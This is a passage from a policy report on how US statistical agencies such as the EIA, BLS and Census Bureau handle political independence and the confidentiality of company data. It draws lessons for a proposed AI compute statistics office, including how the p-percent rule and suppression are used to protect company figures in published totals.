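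The cuts extended beyond energy statistics. The American Statistical Association (2026) found that all 13 principal agencies had lost staff since January 2025. Six had lost at least a third of their workforce and two had lost more than two-thirds. Only six of the 13 had permanent heads on 1 July 2026. The pace of change has slowed this year, according to the Data Rescue Project's *New Report Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies*, but the administration has proposed further cuts for most agencies. It is harder to tell whether officials also interfered with the EIA's work. The association left its 2025 rating of the agency's integrity safeguards unchanged because staff at statistical agencies were hesitant to talk to outsiders or were not allowed to.

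Abbey came to the EIA from a more political background than most Administrators. He had worked on energy at the National Security Council in Trump's first term and been a senior fellow at a conservative think tank in Texas. At his confirmation hearing he promised to leave his "policy role" behind and provide "nonpartisan facts". In December 2025 he said the EIA had become "insular". Bikales (2025) reports in *EIA to launch minerals, data center surveys in modernization push* that he thought the agency had sacrificed relevance to protect its analytical independence. Reuters' *EIA to ditch some existing reports and launch new surveys* (2025) describes his plans to drop some publications, change the *Annual Energy Outlook* and start new surveys, including one of data centres.

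These choices may be sensible, and an agency with a third fewer people has to drop something. They also show how much the 1977 law leaves to one presidential appointee. The Administrator's analysis doesn't need approval from anyone else in the department, so others there can't easily stop an Administrator who wants to slant it. Preventing that depends on the Senate rejecting unsuitable candidates and on career staff speaking up.

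### The dismissal of the labour statistics commissioner

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, publishes the monthly US employment report. Its first estimate comes out before all the surveyed employers have replied, so the BLS revises the figure as more answers arrive. The report for July 2025 showed unexpectedly slow job growth and sharply reduced the estimates for the two previous months. Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August and accused her of manipulating the report.

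In *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, Mutikani (2026) writes that Trump made the accusation without evidence and that there has been no sign of manipulation. Private economists said the dismissal made them worry about whether they could trust the bureau's data. The administration had already disbanded the outside boards that advised the BLS and the Commerce Department on economic statistics, which left fewer independent experts able to vouch for the methods.

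Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the BLS, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. A longtime deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the bureau for about a year. On 7 August 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 to confirm Brett Matsumoto, an inflation specialist who had joined the BLS in 2015. Hours earlier the bureau had again cut its job estimates for the previous two months, by the largest amount since the revisions that led Trump to fire McEntarfer.

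The bureau evidently kept publishing bad news. It reported job losses in some months of 2025 and 2026, and later a jump in inflation. Matsumoto told senators that he would be the only political appointee at the BLS and that career staff would approve any change to data or methods. This is a real safeguard because a commissioner who wanted to alter a figure would need help from career staff, who have little reason to give it.

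Statistical independence depends on statisticians keeping their jobs. The administration plans to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees, mostly career staff who work on policy. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, argues that statisticians do not influence policy themselves, although the numbers they produce affect it, and she fears that the government will ignore this distinction. More than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026.

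So far, lack of resources has done more visible harm to the figures than political pressure. In 2025 the BLS reduced the sample for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown that year left the United States without an official unemployment rate for October, the first month missed in the survey's history.

AI statistics would be especially exposed to accusations of manipulation like the one Trump made. Early totals for compute or business use would rest on incomplete lists of companies and unfamiliar definitions, so large revisions would be normal. An agency could reduce the risk by publishing its revision schedule before the first figures and showing how much early estimates usually change. This would make a false charge of manipulation easier to rebut, though a President could still dismiss the agency's head.

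### Method or policy

The Commerce Department, which contains the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, has intervened more directly. On 4 June 2026 it banned both agencies from adding random noise to published figures, a method of protecting confidential answers. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and without public comment, and that it overrides the agencies' technical expertise. It also calls the order unprecedented, as far as its writers know.

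The Trust Regulation leaves methods to the statistical agency. North Carolina OSBM (2026), the state's budget office, reports the department's answer that the order is a matter of policy. Officials have to balance accuracy, confidentiality and detail, and the department decided that accuracy matters most. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) defends the change as "a positive shift" in how the bureau balances them.

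The department has a point, because no calculation can settle how much detail is worth a given risk to confidentiality. But it could have set the priority and let the statisticians decide how best to meet it. Banning a whole class of techniques looks much more like choosing a method. An Energy Secretary would find it harder to do something similar at the EIA, because subsection (d) was enacted by Congress and specifically covers analysis. A law for AI statistics could settle who decides by stating which choices belong to the department and giving the agency the rest.

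On 19 August the Commerce Department also revised its scientific integrity policy. NPR found that the new version no longer includes a commitment that its agencies' findings "are not suppressed, delayed, or altered for political purposes". The day before, the Census Bureau had issued a report without named authors that made claims about non-citizen voting. Robert Santos, a former director of the bureau, said that no career experts had worked on it. The department did not respond to NPR's questions. The department's internal policy cannot override the Trust Regulation, so the legal duty remains, but employees under pressure have lost a rule they could cite to their managers.

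### An agency outside its ministry

Britain has tried to avoid these problems by taking its main statistical office out of ministers' control. The Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 set up the UK Statistics Authority, which answers to Parliament and is not part of any minister's department. The authority oversees the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces the main economic figures, and has a regulatory arm that can publicly criticise ministers for misusing statistics. In 2017 the ONS stopped giving ministers and officials early access to its figures.

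The ONS still had serious problems. In October 2023 it suspended its main employment estimates from the Labour Force Survey, a voluntary household survey, because the response rate had fallen below 20 per cent. Robert Devereux, a retired senior civil servant who reviewed the ONS in 2025, blamed most of the problems with its core economic statistics on the organisation itself. He found that it had favoured new projects over routine but essential work, and that senior managers were reluctant to hear bad news.

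Ministers had not caused those failures, and the authority's legal independence did little to prevent them. An AI statistics office outside any department would be harder for a minister to pressure, but it would also need someone to notice when its response rates were falling and its managers had stopped listening. Britain's regulatory arm is supposed to do this, but it belongs to the same authority as the ONS. That is a reason to put the auditor of any new AI agency in a separate body.

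## Who may see a company's answers

The EIA's Administrator can publish a forecast that embarrasses the Energy Secretary, but generally cannot withhold the underlying data from the Secretary's staff. Subsection (f) of the agency's 1977 law, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires the Administrator to promptly give any other Energy Department office whatever information or analysis it requests. The requesting office decides whether the material relates to its work. Committees of Congress have a similar right. Under another section of the Code, information a committee obtains becomes its property, and congressional rules mostly govern further disclosure.

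A statistical agency's independence lets it publish what it finds, but doesn't by itself keep companies' answers confidential from regulators or prosecutors. An AI developer that had to report its training runs would probably worry more about those officials reading its answers than about the published totals.

### Shell Oil and the antitrust lawyers

In October 1978 the EIA sent 27 large energy companies Form EIA-28, the first version of the standard financial report that Congress had ordered the year before. The EIA told the companies that it would pass their answers, with company names attached, to four other parts of the government, including the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Both enforce antitrust law, so companies would be supplying detailed accounts to the officials most likely to sue them.

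The EIA did require any agency that wanted the data to state in writing that it needed them for its lawful duties. The agency also had to promise not to pass them on, except in legal proceedings, under the Freedom of Information Act, or to Congress and its auditors. The company would get ten days' notice before the EIA handed anything over, and another ten before the receiving agency disclosed it to anyone else.

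Eight oil companies challenged the plan in court in March 1979, including Gulf Oil, which had earlier supported compulsory reporting. Their main complaint, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware described it in *Shell Oil Co. v. Dept. of Energy* (1979), was that antitrust lawyers had shaped the form to suit their own investigations. The two sides largely agreed on the facts. Officials from the Justice Department and the FTC had proposed questions, partly to help with antitrust work, and the EIA had adopted many of them. It had also turned many down, including a request that oil companies split their profits between refining and marketing. The companies' own analysis suggested that the EIA had rejected more than half of the proposals outright.

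The judge ruled for the government that August. Congress had told the EIA to collect data on competition in the energy industry, so the same question could serve both energy policy and antitrust enforcement. To oppose sharing, the companies relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless a law authorises them to. The judge found that authority in the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which provides for disclosure to other federal departments "for official use upon request", in a way that preserves confidentiality. The judge reasoned that the law protects trade secrets to preserve their commercial value, and that only disclosure to the public, or to someone who might use them in the market, puts that value at risk. This reasoning does not address a company's fear of being prosecuted.

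The companies also invoked subsection (d), which protects the EIA's independence. They alleged that the Administrator, Lincoln Moses, had at first wanted to keep some proprietary data confidential but had given in to Energy Secretary James Schlesinger in April 1978. The judge found that this episode concerned the department's general disclosure policy, and that the EIA had decided on its own how to treat Form EIA-28. The judge added that the argument would have failed anyway, because subsection (d) covers collecting and analysing data, not disclosing them, and does not forbid an Administrator to seek approval.

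The Federal Reports Act of 1942 restricted the sharing of data that an agency had declared confidential when it collected them. The EIA made no such declaration for Form EIA-28, though one might have helped the companies more.

The companies lost on appeal, and in March 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court (1981) refused to hear the case. Such a refusal does not endorse the lower courts' reasoning. Justice Lewis Powell dissented from the refusal. He noted that the EIA was making the 27 companies respond to 7,200 requests for information, which covered virtually every aspect of their finances. Prosecutors might use the EIA to get information that legal safeguards would stop them from demanding directly, and Powell did not want the agency's power to become "a blanket discovery authority" for them. The district court had postponed that problem by saying that companies could object if an agency ever used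 the data against them in a particular case, but by then the prosecutors would already have read the answers.

### From permission to duty

The 1979 ruling established that the EIA may share companies' answers, and in 1991 the Justice Department concluded that the EIA must share them. *Federal Statistical Confidentiality and Business Data*, Anderson and Seltzer's history of disputes between statisticians and law enforcement, describes the background. Oil prices rose during a heating oil crisis in December 1989 and again during the Persian Gulf crisis, and the Justice Department began investigating oil companies for price-fixing. It asked the EIA for data on individual firms. The EIA refused because it believed that a statistical agency should not supply data for law enforcement, and the department closed its investigation without the data.

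The question then went to the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch and is itself part of the Justice Department. According to an EIA notice about its electricity surveys, the office concluded on 20 March 1991 that the 1974 law requires the EIA to give company-specific data to the Justice Department, or to any other federal agency that requests them for official use, which may include enforcing federal law.

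Suppose the EIA used the same 1974 law to ask data centre operators how many chips they have, without promising stronger confidentiality. On the Justice Department's reading, the EIA would then have to hand over a named operator's answer if antitrust lawyers or export control officials requested it.

### What prosecutors wanted from statisticians

The 1991 dispute closely resembled an earlier one. In the 1950s the Bureau of Mines, part of the Interior Department, collected oil statistics through voluntary surveys. Its forms let a company tick a box to keep its data confidential, except from defence agencies. Petrol prices jumped after Egypt seized the Suez Canal, and in February 1957 Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked the Interior Department to open all its petroleum files to the Justice Department and the FBI.

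The bureau's director, Marling Ankeny, resisted for more than a year. He warned that the statistics could become worthless if a single large company stopped cooperating. His superiors backed him at first but then gave in. Officials at the White House budget office, which oversaw federal statistics, decided they lacked the legal power to stop the transfer. One of them, Peyton Stapp, wrote that "the fewer people who know about this Interior case the better", because wider knowledge could damage the whole statistical system.

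A grand jury indicted 29 oil companies in May 1958, and a judge acquitted them in February 1960. Anderson and Seltzer found no evidence that the dispute over the bureau's data played any part in the trial, so the government seems to have gained little by breaking its promise.

The Census Bureau had a much stronger confidentiality law, which made its data more attractive to investigators. Edwin Goldfield, then a senior census official, later recalled FTC staff asking for companies' answers to the census of manufactures. Goldfield told them to copy the questionnaire, put the FTC's name on it and send it out themselves. The staff replied that companies answered the Census Bureau honestly because it guaranteed confidentiality, whereas the same questions from the FTC would be "like asking them to testify against themselves". Using the census forms as evidence would have given companies a reason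 to stop trusting that guarantee.

Goldfield refused, so the FTC sought the copies that companies kept in their own files. St. Regis Paper Company would not hand over its copies, and in December 1961 the Supreme Court ruled against it, six to three. The majority read the census law as restricting only what government officials did with the reports they received. Justice Hugo Black objected that the government had promised companies not to use their answers for "taxation, investigation, or regulation", and should not escape the promise by "picayunish haggling" over its scope.

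While the case was pending, the Census Bureau's director, Richard Scammon, wrote to the Justice Department that lawsuits of this kind had caused widespread suspicion among businesses. He said that the bureau was missing reports for a few basic series from some of its largest companies, and that businesses were growing more reluctant to report voluntarily. His letter is some of the better evidence that companies become less willing to report when they see a promise of confidentiality weaken, though he was arguing for his own agency and gave no counts.

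In October 1962 Congress sided with the statisticians, making the copies of census returns that companies keep immune from legal process and barring their use as evidence without the company's consent. Emanuel Celler, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had wanted to open the original returns to antitrust enforcers as well as the copies. He said that justice should not become "blind man's buff, played by different departments of the same government".

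The US government has set aside even the census promise in wartime. In 1910 President Taft proclaimed that the census had nothing to do with army service or law enforcement, but during the First World War officials used that year's answers to investigate and prosecute men who had avoided the draft. In March 1942 Congress allowed the Commerce Secretary to give any of the department's records, including census returns, to any agency that requested them in writing for use in conducting the war, a provision it repealed after the war. Governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, so an AI company would have good reason to ask what would happen to its answers in an emergency.

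### The CIPSEA pledge

Before 2002, the protection of a company's answers depended largely on which agency had sent the form. Congress passed CIPSEA that year to bind every federal statistical agency to the same promise of confidentiality, and re-enacted it in a law dated January 2019.

The version of CIPSEA now in the U.S. Code applies when an agency collects data under a pledge of confidentiality and for exclusively statistical purposes. The agency's staff may then use the data only for those purposes. They may not disclose identifiable data for any other use unless the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves, and no other law forbids the disclosure. CIPSEA does not include the 1942 act's exception for agencies with their own power to compel the same information, which prosecutors had used to get the Bureau of Mines files.

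A statistical agency can collect data for nonstatistical purposes where the law allows it. But it must keep those data clearly distinct, and must tell the public before collection that the data could be used this way. It cannot promise to use answers only for statistics and then, after seeing them, use them for something else.

Under the pledge, contractors and other outsiders may also see the forms if the agency appoints them as agents through a contract or a special agreement. Agents may do only statistical work, and they face the same limits and penalties as employees. The EIA's *Annual Report on Implementation of CIPSEA* (2019) reports that 574 people completed the yearly training that the agency requires for access to protected data in 2018. Of these, 128 were federal employees and 446 worked for contractors. Among the contractors' staff, 195 collected or managed data, 112 processed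 or analysed data or planned the work, and 139 provided computer support.

The EIA requires agents to sign nondisclosure statements, and contractors must check for conflicts of interest before they subcontract advisory work. That check would be harder for an AI survey, because relatively few people understand large training runs well enough to question a developer's figures, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or hope to.

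Employees and agents who have sworn to observe the law's limits commit a felony if they wilfully disclose protected data, knowing that the law forbids it. Each faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. These penalties would probably deter someone from selling a company's figures to a competitor, but an employee who exposed a database by accident would not be committing this crime.

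CIPSEA may also have the gap that led St. Regis to lose its case. Its main protections cover data that an agency has acquired and do not mention the copy in a company's own files. A court might therefore let a regulator subpoena that copy, as the Supreme Court did in 1961. Even if Congress protected the copy, investigators could still use their existing powers to demand the underlying business records, because the pledge only stops them from getting the facts from the statistical agency.

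### National security and cybersecurity

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI seek a court order for "any tangible things" relevant to certain terrorism and intelligence investigations. Read literally, the phrase could include a census form.

*Census Confidentiality and the PATRIOT Act* (2010), which the Office of Legal Counsel wrote at the Commerce Department's request, concluded that nothing in the PATRIOT Act would force the department to release protected census answers. The office noted that the executive branch had presumed for more than sixty years that general laws about access to information do not override the specific protection for the census. The FBI agreed with the conclusion, but the Justice Department's National Security Division argued that section 215 of the act might allow an order to release the answers.

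The opinion supports confidentiality, but a later Congress could still remove it. The same act expressly allowed senior Justice Department officials to seek court orders for confidential records held by the Department of Education. The Office of Legal Counsel relied heavily on the long history of census law. CIPSEA is much younger, so government lawyers might be less ready to presume that it survives a broadly worded security law. Anderson and Seltzer also doubted that officials could withstand "a sustained assault" on CIPSEA in the name of an important enough public purpose. In their account, officials and courts had often been unsympathetic to confidentiality, while Congress had usually defended it once the dispute became public.

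There is already a limited exception for cybersecurity. A 2015 law requires civilian federal agencies to run their network traffic through EINSTEIN, a Department of Homeland Security system that looks for attacks. In its slides, the Bureau of Labor Statistics says the new technology "trumps" CIPSEA. If the system flags something, Homeland Security can access the information and use it to respond to the threat. That use is nonstatistical, but it is much narrower than a price-fixing investigation, and most companies would want a database of their secrets monitored for intruders.

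### Three ways the EIA treats data

The EIA's surveys fall roughly into three groups.

**Public.** The 1977 law requires the EIA to release information on request unless it falls under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. The cryptocurrency survey, Form EIA-862, came close to this treatment because its promise of protection was narrow. The exemption for commercial information can cover sensitive answers, but the EIA's 2001 policy for electricity surveys required a company to prove that it faced actual competition and that disclosure was likely to cause it substantial harm. The Supreme Court rejected the substantial-harm test in 2019, which made the exemption easier to use.

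**Answers to some forms are protected from the public but open to the government.** Form EIA-810, the monthly refinery report, is one such form, as Form EIA-28 once was. The EIA can withhold a refiner's trade secrets from competitors and journalists, but not from other federal agencies, congressional committees or a court that orders their release.

The CIPSEA pledge limits survey answers to statistical use. In 2018 the EIA applied it to 11 surveys, one of them suspended at the time. They included Form EIA-914, the monthly report on oil and gas production, and Form EIA-912, the weekly report on natural gas in storage. Others covered uranium, fuel prices, and energy use in homes and commercial buildings.

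An oil producer's monthly output gets the strictest protection but a refiner's does not, so commercial sensitivity alone does not determine the level of protection. Congress sometimes sets the level itself for a single survey. The 1977 law, as amended, orders the EIA to protect individual answers when it surveys manufacturers' energy use and demand for renewable fuels. A law on AI data could set the protection for each question separately. Limiting answers to statistical use might suit chip counts or business adoption, but it would be much less suitable for evidence that a particular model is dangerous, because no official could act on that evidence.

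### What secrecy costs

Celler's complaint also applies outside prosecution. If one agency won't share a company's answers, another may have to ask the company the same questions again or do without the information. FTC chairman Edward Howrey made this point in 1953, when the Census Bureau would give the commission only what it gave the general public.

The EIA proposed to keep more data about individual power plants confidential. Electricity markets were opening to competition, and it worried that plant-level figures would now reveal commercial secrets. Staff at the FTC (2001) objected that the change might be premature and could weaken oversight of electricity markets early in the transition.

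According to the FTC, the staff objected because antitrust and regulatory agencies often used computer simulations of the power grid to design market reforms and judge proposed mergers. These simulations require data on each plant's fuel, fuel costs and output. National totals are little use for working out whether two particular companies could raise prices in one region after a merger. The staff suggested that if the EIA went ahead anyway, it could reduce the harm by giving state and federal agencies selective access. The commissioners voted 5–0 to let the staff submit the comment, which remained the staff's own view.

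The FTC staff did not show that confidentiality had harmed a merger review, and they had an interest in keeping their access. But they identified a real drawback of confidentiality, which would also apply to AI data. A grid planner needs to know where a large data centre will connect and how quickly its demand could rise, and a regional total may not show either. Selective access would solve much of the planner's problem, but it would also bring back the danger Powell described unless the law limited what each agency could do with the answers.

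The EIA's revised electricity policy took effect on 30 November 2001. It applied the same public disclosure rules to all market participants, whereas the earlier rules had varied with the kind of company filing the form. The agency also reserved the right to reconsider any item later. That is sensible in a changing industry, but under such a policy a company cannot be sure that next year's answers will get the same protection as this year's.

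### Whether companies trust the pledge

The 2015 cybersecurity law forced agencies to reconsider the wording of their pledges, because a pledge that mentioned only employees and agents was no longer quite accurate. In 2016, seven statistical agencies, including the EIA, jointly studied how changing the wording might affect respondents, according to Bournazian (2019).

The EIA (2016) prepared an interview script for asking companies how much they trusted the federal government with their data, and how the EIA compared. Interviewers were to ask whether people had heard of CIPSEA and what they thought "statistical purposes" meant. They would also read a list of possible readers, including EIA contractors, the tax authorities, a member of Congress and White House staff, and ask which could see the company's answers. Someone who says they trust the pledge may be wrong about whom it keeps out.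 In a separate script, the EIA asked how companies felt about university researchers using their data and about the agency putting more company-level data on its website.

The agencies wanted to be honest about the new screening without frightening people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics slides paired "informed consent" with "alarming respondents", and the EIA's interviewers were to ask companies for wording that would balance the two. One version the EIA tested named the Department of Homeland Security. The pledge in use by 2018 mentions "cybersecurity screening of transmitted data" but not who does it.

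The interview evidence that companies trust statistical agencies is weak. In one EIA study, staff contacted 243 companies that answer the agency's confidential surveys and got 57 interviews. Companies that distrust the agency were probably less likely to agree to one. Government researchers also tested new pledge wording on 30 volunteers in the Washington area and 1,067 online workers. The participants gave it no particular attention, but they were members of the public with no trade secrets to lose.

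Companies' actions are more informative than what they tell an interviewer. Eight oil companies sued over Form EIA-28, and large businesses held back census reports while the courts were deciding whether the FTC could read them. Scammon explained in 1961 that the Census Bureau needed companies to return forms promptly, before their lawyers had considered what else the government might do with the answers. A frontier developer's lawyers would read a mandatory survey about its training runs and check the statute for exceptions to the confidentiality pledge on the form.

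## How totals are published without exposing a company

A statistical agency can expose a company's data by publishing a total, even if no one breaks the confidentiality pledge. If it publishes the total compute of all AI developers in a region with only two, each can subtract its own figure to get the other's. With three or more developers, subtraction gives only an estimate of a competitor's figure, but the estimate can be very good if the other developers are small.

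Suppose three developers have 50, 40 and 5 units of compute in one region (a unit might be ten thousand chips), and the agency publishes the total of 95. The developer with 40 units can subtract its own 40 and learn that its two rivals have 55 between them, so the larger rival has at most 55, only 10 per cent above the true figure. The second-largest company can always make the closest estimate this way. The smallest company's estimate of the largest is much less accurate because it has so little to subtract. The largest company overestimates the second-largest by the same 5 units, but that is an error of 12.5 per cent.

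### The p-percent rule

Under a standard that the EIA adopted in 2008, staff test a total with the p-percent rule if the agency has promised to protect the answers behind it. If T is the total and x1 and x2 are the two largest answers, they withhold T when

T − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1

The left side is the sum of all the answers except the two largest, which is also how much the second-largest company would overestimate the largest company's answer. The right side is the smallest error the agency will allow. With p set at 15, the regional total above leaves a remainder of 5, below the limit of 7.5, so the agency must withhold it. A total from one or two companies fails at any value of p, because nothing remains after the subtraction.

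In an invented country, five developers hold 50, 25, 15, 7 and 3 units. The total is 100, and the remainder after subtracting the two largest holdings is 25. This is well above the limit of 7.5, so the agency can publish the total. The developer with 25 units learns only that its largest rival has no more than 75, when the true figure is 50.

A total can fail the test even when five companies contribute to it. The EIA illustrates its rule with five coal producers in Kansas that report 230, 62, 11, 10 and 4 thousand tons. The three smallest figures add up to 25, which is less than 15 per cent of the largest (34.5), so the state's total has to stay out of the table.

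Averages need the same test. In another of the EIA's examples, one company sells three quarters of the natural gas that industrial customers in a state buy, so the average price is close to that company's price. The EIA applies the test to the volumes sold and withholds the average price if they fail. An agency that published an average price for renting AI chips would have to apply the test to the chip-hours each provider rented out.

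A company that has not answered may also need protection. If the agency estimates the missing answer from the company's previous report, the estimate may be close to the true figure, and the EIA generally treats it as a real answer when it applies the rule.

### Dominance and the secrecy of p

The office that publishes the data chooses p. A lower value lets it publish more figures but gives companies less protection. Suppose one company accounts for 85 per cent of a total, the next largest for 5 per cent and the rest for 10 per cent. If p is 5, the rest must account for at least 4.25 per cent of the total, which is 5 per cent of the largest company's share. They account for 10 per cent, so the office can publish the total even though most of it comes from one company.

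A dominance rule would stop this. It withholds a total if the largest n companies account for k per cent or more of it. If n is 1 and k is 80, the agency withholds any total in which one company accounts for at least 80 per cent. The EIA lets its offices add a dominance rule to the p-percent rule if its head of statistical methods approves. Those offices withhold any total that fails either rule. A dominance rule alone would work poorly for AI. In the region with 50, 40 and 5 units, the largest developer has only 53 per cent of the total, so the total passes the rule even though the second-largest developer can estimate its rival's units to within 10 per cent.

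The EIA also keeps its chosen value of p secret. In the five-developer country, the company with 25 units knows that the others have 75. If it also knows that p is 15, it can infer from the published total that the remainder is at least 15 per cent of the largest answer. Its largest rival could then have at most about 65 units, rather than 75. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the agency had a good reason to withhold a figure. An AI statistics office could disclose the value only to its auditors.

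### Withholding further figures

Withholding one figure doesn't protect a company if readers can work it out from the others. Suppose the five developers' compute is spread over two regions. The eastern region holds 30 units from the largest developer, 20 from the second-largest and 3 from the smallest. The 3 units left after the two largest are below the limit of 4.5, so the agency withholds the regional total of 53. The western total of 47 easily passes the same test, but if the agency publishes it alongside the national total of 100, anyone can subtract to find the eastern figure. The agency therefore has to withhold both regional totals and publish only the national one.

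Statisticians call the extra withholding complementary suppression. It removes more figures when a table has both rows and columns. In the invented table below, only the figure for training in the north, 95 units, fails the p-percent rule. W marks a figure the agency withholds, and the brackets show the number readers would not see.

| Region | Training | Serving users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
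| North | W (95) | W (60) | 155 |
| South | 70 | 90 | 160 |
| West | W (55) | W (80) | 135 |
| Total | 220 | 230 | 450 |

The agency has to hide a second figure in the northern row and a second in the training column. Each of those needs another hidden figure in its own column or row, and one figure can serve for both, so protecting one figure removes four of the six. The EIA uses the same code, W, and in the legend of a 2026 table on natural gas supply it still defines it as "withheld to avoid disclosure of individual company data".

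Even this may not be enough, so the EIA's standard calls for an audit of the pattern. The auditor treats the rows and columns as equations and calculates the lowest and highest value each hidden figure could have. Here the northern training figure could be anywhere from 15 to 150, which looks safe. But if a single company did all the training in the west, it would know that the hidden western figure is 55 and could solve the rest of the table to recover the 95 exactly. An agency should therefore avoid using one company's answer to hide another's.

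Repeated publication adds another risk. The EIA warns its offices that changing which figures are withheld between releases makes an accidental disclosure more likely, because a figure hidden in one table may be easy to infer from an earlier one. Keeping the same pattern would be hard in the AI industry, where the set of companies changes quickly. If a sixth developer opened its first data centre in a region where little else had changed, the rise in the regional total would roughly equal that developer's compute.

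### Why AI totals are harder to protect

Combining figures that pass the p-percent rule always gives a total that passes, but dividing a total that passes can produce parts that fail. For an industry with a few dominant companies, an agency may therefore be able to publish a national total and very little else. The most useful breakdowns of AI compute, such as by region or between training and serving users, are also the most likely to leave only one or two companies in a cell.

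The agency's choice to count sites or owners also matters. A state with twelve large data centres might seem to have enough respondents, but if two companies own all twelve, each can subtract its own figure from the published total to find the other's. The agency would have to group the sites by owner before testing whether the total is safe to publish. For AI, it might also have to ask who rents the chips, since the sensitive figure may belong to the tenant.

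The p-percent rule also assumes that a company knows little about its rivals beyond what the agency publishes. But the second-largest of the five developers might already be able to estimate the combined compute of the three smallest to within 20 per cent. Those three have 25 units, so it would put their combined compute between 20 and 30. Subtracting this and its own 25 from the published 100, it would conclude that the largest developer has between 45 and 55 units. The true figure is 50, so the developer could estimate its rival's compute to within 10 per cent from a total that comfortably passed the rule.

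Earlier EIA standards used a version called the pq rule, in which q stands for how closely companies can estimate each other's figures before publication. The EIA treats the two rules as mathematically equivalent, because an agency can allow for outside knowledge by raising p. In this example, with q at 20, the agency would have to raise p from 15 to 75. The limit would then be 37.5, and because the remainder would still be only 25, the agency would have to withhold even the national total.

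Oil companies already face this kind of outside scrutiny. According to the EIA's *Petroleum Supply Reporting System* (2026), private firms use aerial and satellite images to estimate how much crude oil is stored at Cushing, Oklahoma. They also use the EIA's figures, at least to show clients that their estimates are credible. Official totals and private estimates can therefore reveal more together than either does alone. Outside researchers could likewise check their estimates of AI developers' compute against a reliable national total.

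A cloud company that develops its own models and rents chips to other developers could learn even more from a published total, because it knows how many chips those customers use. If the second-largest of the five developers hosted all three of the smallest, it could subtract their answers as well as its own from the total and find the largest developer's compute exactly. An agency would need to know about these arrangements before it ran the test, and could treat a cloud company and its customers as one respondent when deciding what to publish.

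### What the EIA protects

The EIA does not apply the p-percent rule to many of its best-known surveys. Its standard allows an exemption if the agency announces in the Federal Register that it will not protect the totals and receives no substantive objection. It must also tell respondents that the totals are not protected. On Form EIA-861, the annual survey of electricity companies, the EIA warns that a knowledgeable person may be able to "closely estimate" a respondent's answers.

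The EIA's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026) lists one exception for electricity, the cost of building power plants. For surveys under the CIPSEA pledge, the agency applies disclosure limitation to totals before releasing them, according to its *2018 CIPSEA report*. In November 2026, the EIA proposed a national survey of data centres, and it plans to publish the results only as totals, under CIPSEA, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026).

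| Survey | Treatment of published figures |
|---|---|
| Monthly refinery report (EIA-810) | No disclosure limitation; the EIA may publish each refinery's crude distillation capacity by name |
| Monthly oil import report (EIA-814) | Answers are public, company by company |
| Main power plant and electricity sales surveys (EIA-860, 861 and 923) | No disclosure limitation, except for plant construction costs |
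| Power marketers' monthly sales (EIA-861M) | Some company figures stay confidential until nine months after the reporting year |
| Hourly grid operations (EIA-930) | No protected answers |
| Surveys under CIPSEA, including monthly oil and gas production (EIA-914) | Disclosure limitation before release |
| Proposed data centre survey (EIA-872) | Totals only, under CIPSEA |

A data centre survey could follow the refinery survey, which publishes capacity but keeps most operating figures confidential. It could publish each site's maximum power demand, which would help grid planners, and keep actual use confidential. Rivals would then know an upper limit on each site's use, so the agency would have to account for the public figure when testing whether its totals reveal a company's data.

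Refiners do not seem to object to the lack of protection. When the EIA asked for comments on its petroleum surveys in September 2025, the only reply was a letter of support from the Bureau of Economic Analysis. This is weak evidence of consent, because many respondents may not have understood what the EIA was declining to do. Bournazian's *Survey Respondents' Perceptions on Data Confidentiality and Data Sharing* reports that 79 per cent of the people interviewed at energy companies did not recognise the term "disclosure limitation methodologies". Frontier developers would be more likely to notice and object.

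An agency that changes its rules still holds answers that companies gave under the old ones. The EIA's *Policy for Statistical Tables Based on Historical Electric Power Survey Information* (2003) dealt separately with tables built from electricity data that the agency had collected under a pledge of confidentiality. A new AI survey should state at the start how long companies' answers will stay confidential.

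### Ranges, delay and consent

An agency that cannot publish an exact total can publish a range. Suppose it sorts regional totals into bands of 50 to 100 units, 100 to 200 and 200 to 400. The region with 95 units is then published as 50 to 100. Subtracting its own 40 units, the developer can work out only that its rivals have 10 to 60 units in total, so its main rival could have as many as 60. That is 20 per cent above the true figure of 50, more than the 15 per cent required when p is 15.

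With bands this wide, readers cannot tell 51 units from 99. They would miss most of the changes in a mature industry, but if AI compute doubled every year, a region would move up a band each year and readers could follow the trend. The agency has to set the bands before it sees the responses, because bands drawn around the real figures would reveal those figures. When a region moves up, close observers will guess that its total has only just passed the new band's lower limit.

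Delaying publication protects companies because a figure loses commercial value as it ages. The EIA holds back some of the power marketers' monthly answers until nine months after the end of the year, then treats them as no longer sensitive and may publish them by company. A similar delay might suit chip counts, since a fast-growing fleet soon differs greatly from last year's. It would work less well for the location of a planned data centre or the terms of a long power contract, which can stay sensitive for years. Late figures are also of little use to officials who need to respond to a sudden increase in demand. An agency could not release answers this way if it collected them under the CIPSEA pledge, because the pledge does not lapse after nine months.

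The EIA's standard also allows respondents to sign a waiver that lets the agency publish, but notes that this complicates the testing when only some of them sign. In the earlier example of a region with 50, 40 and 5 units, if the largest developer consents and the agency publishes its 50 along with the total, each of the other two can work out the other's answer exactly. If the two largest both consent, everyone can work out the smallest developer's figure. All three have to agree before the total is safe to release, so the company with 5 units can block publication of the region's total.

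If a company announces its own compute to impress investors, the effect on its rivals is the same as if it had signed a waiver, and the agency cannot prevent this. Before each release, staff would have to check what developers had said in public and repeat the test with the disclosed figures removed.

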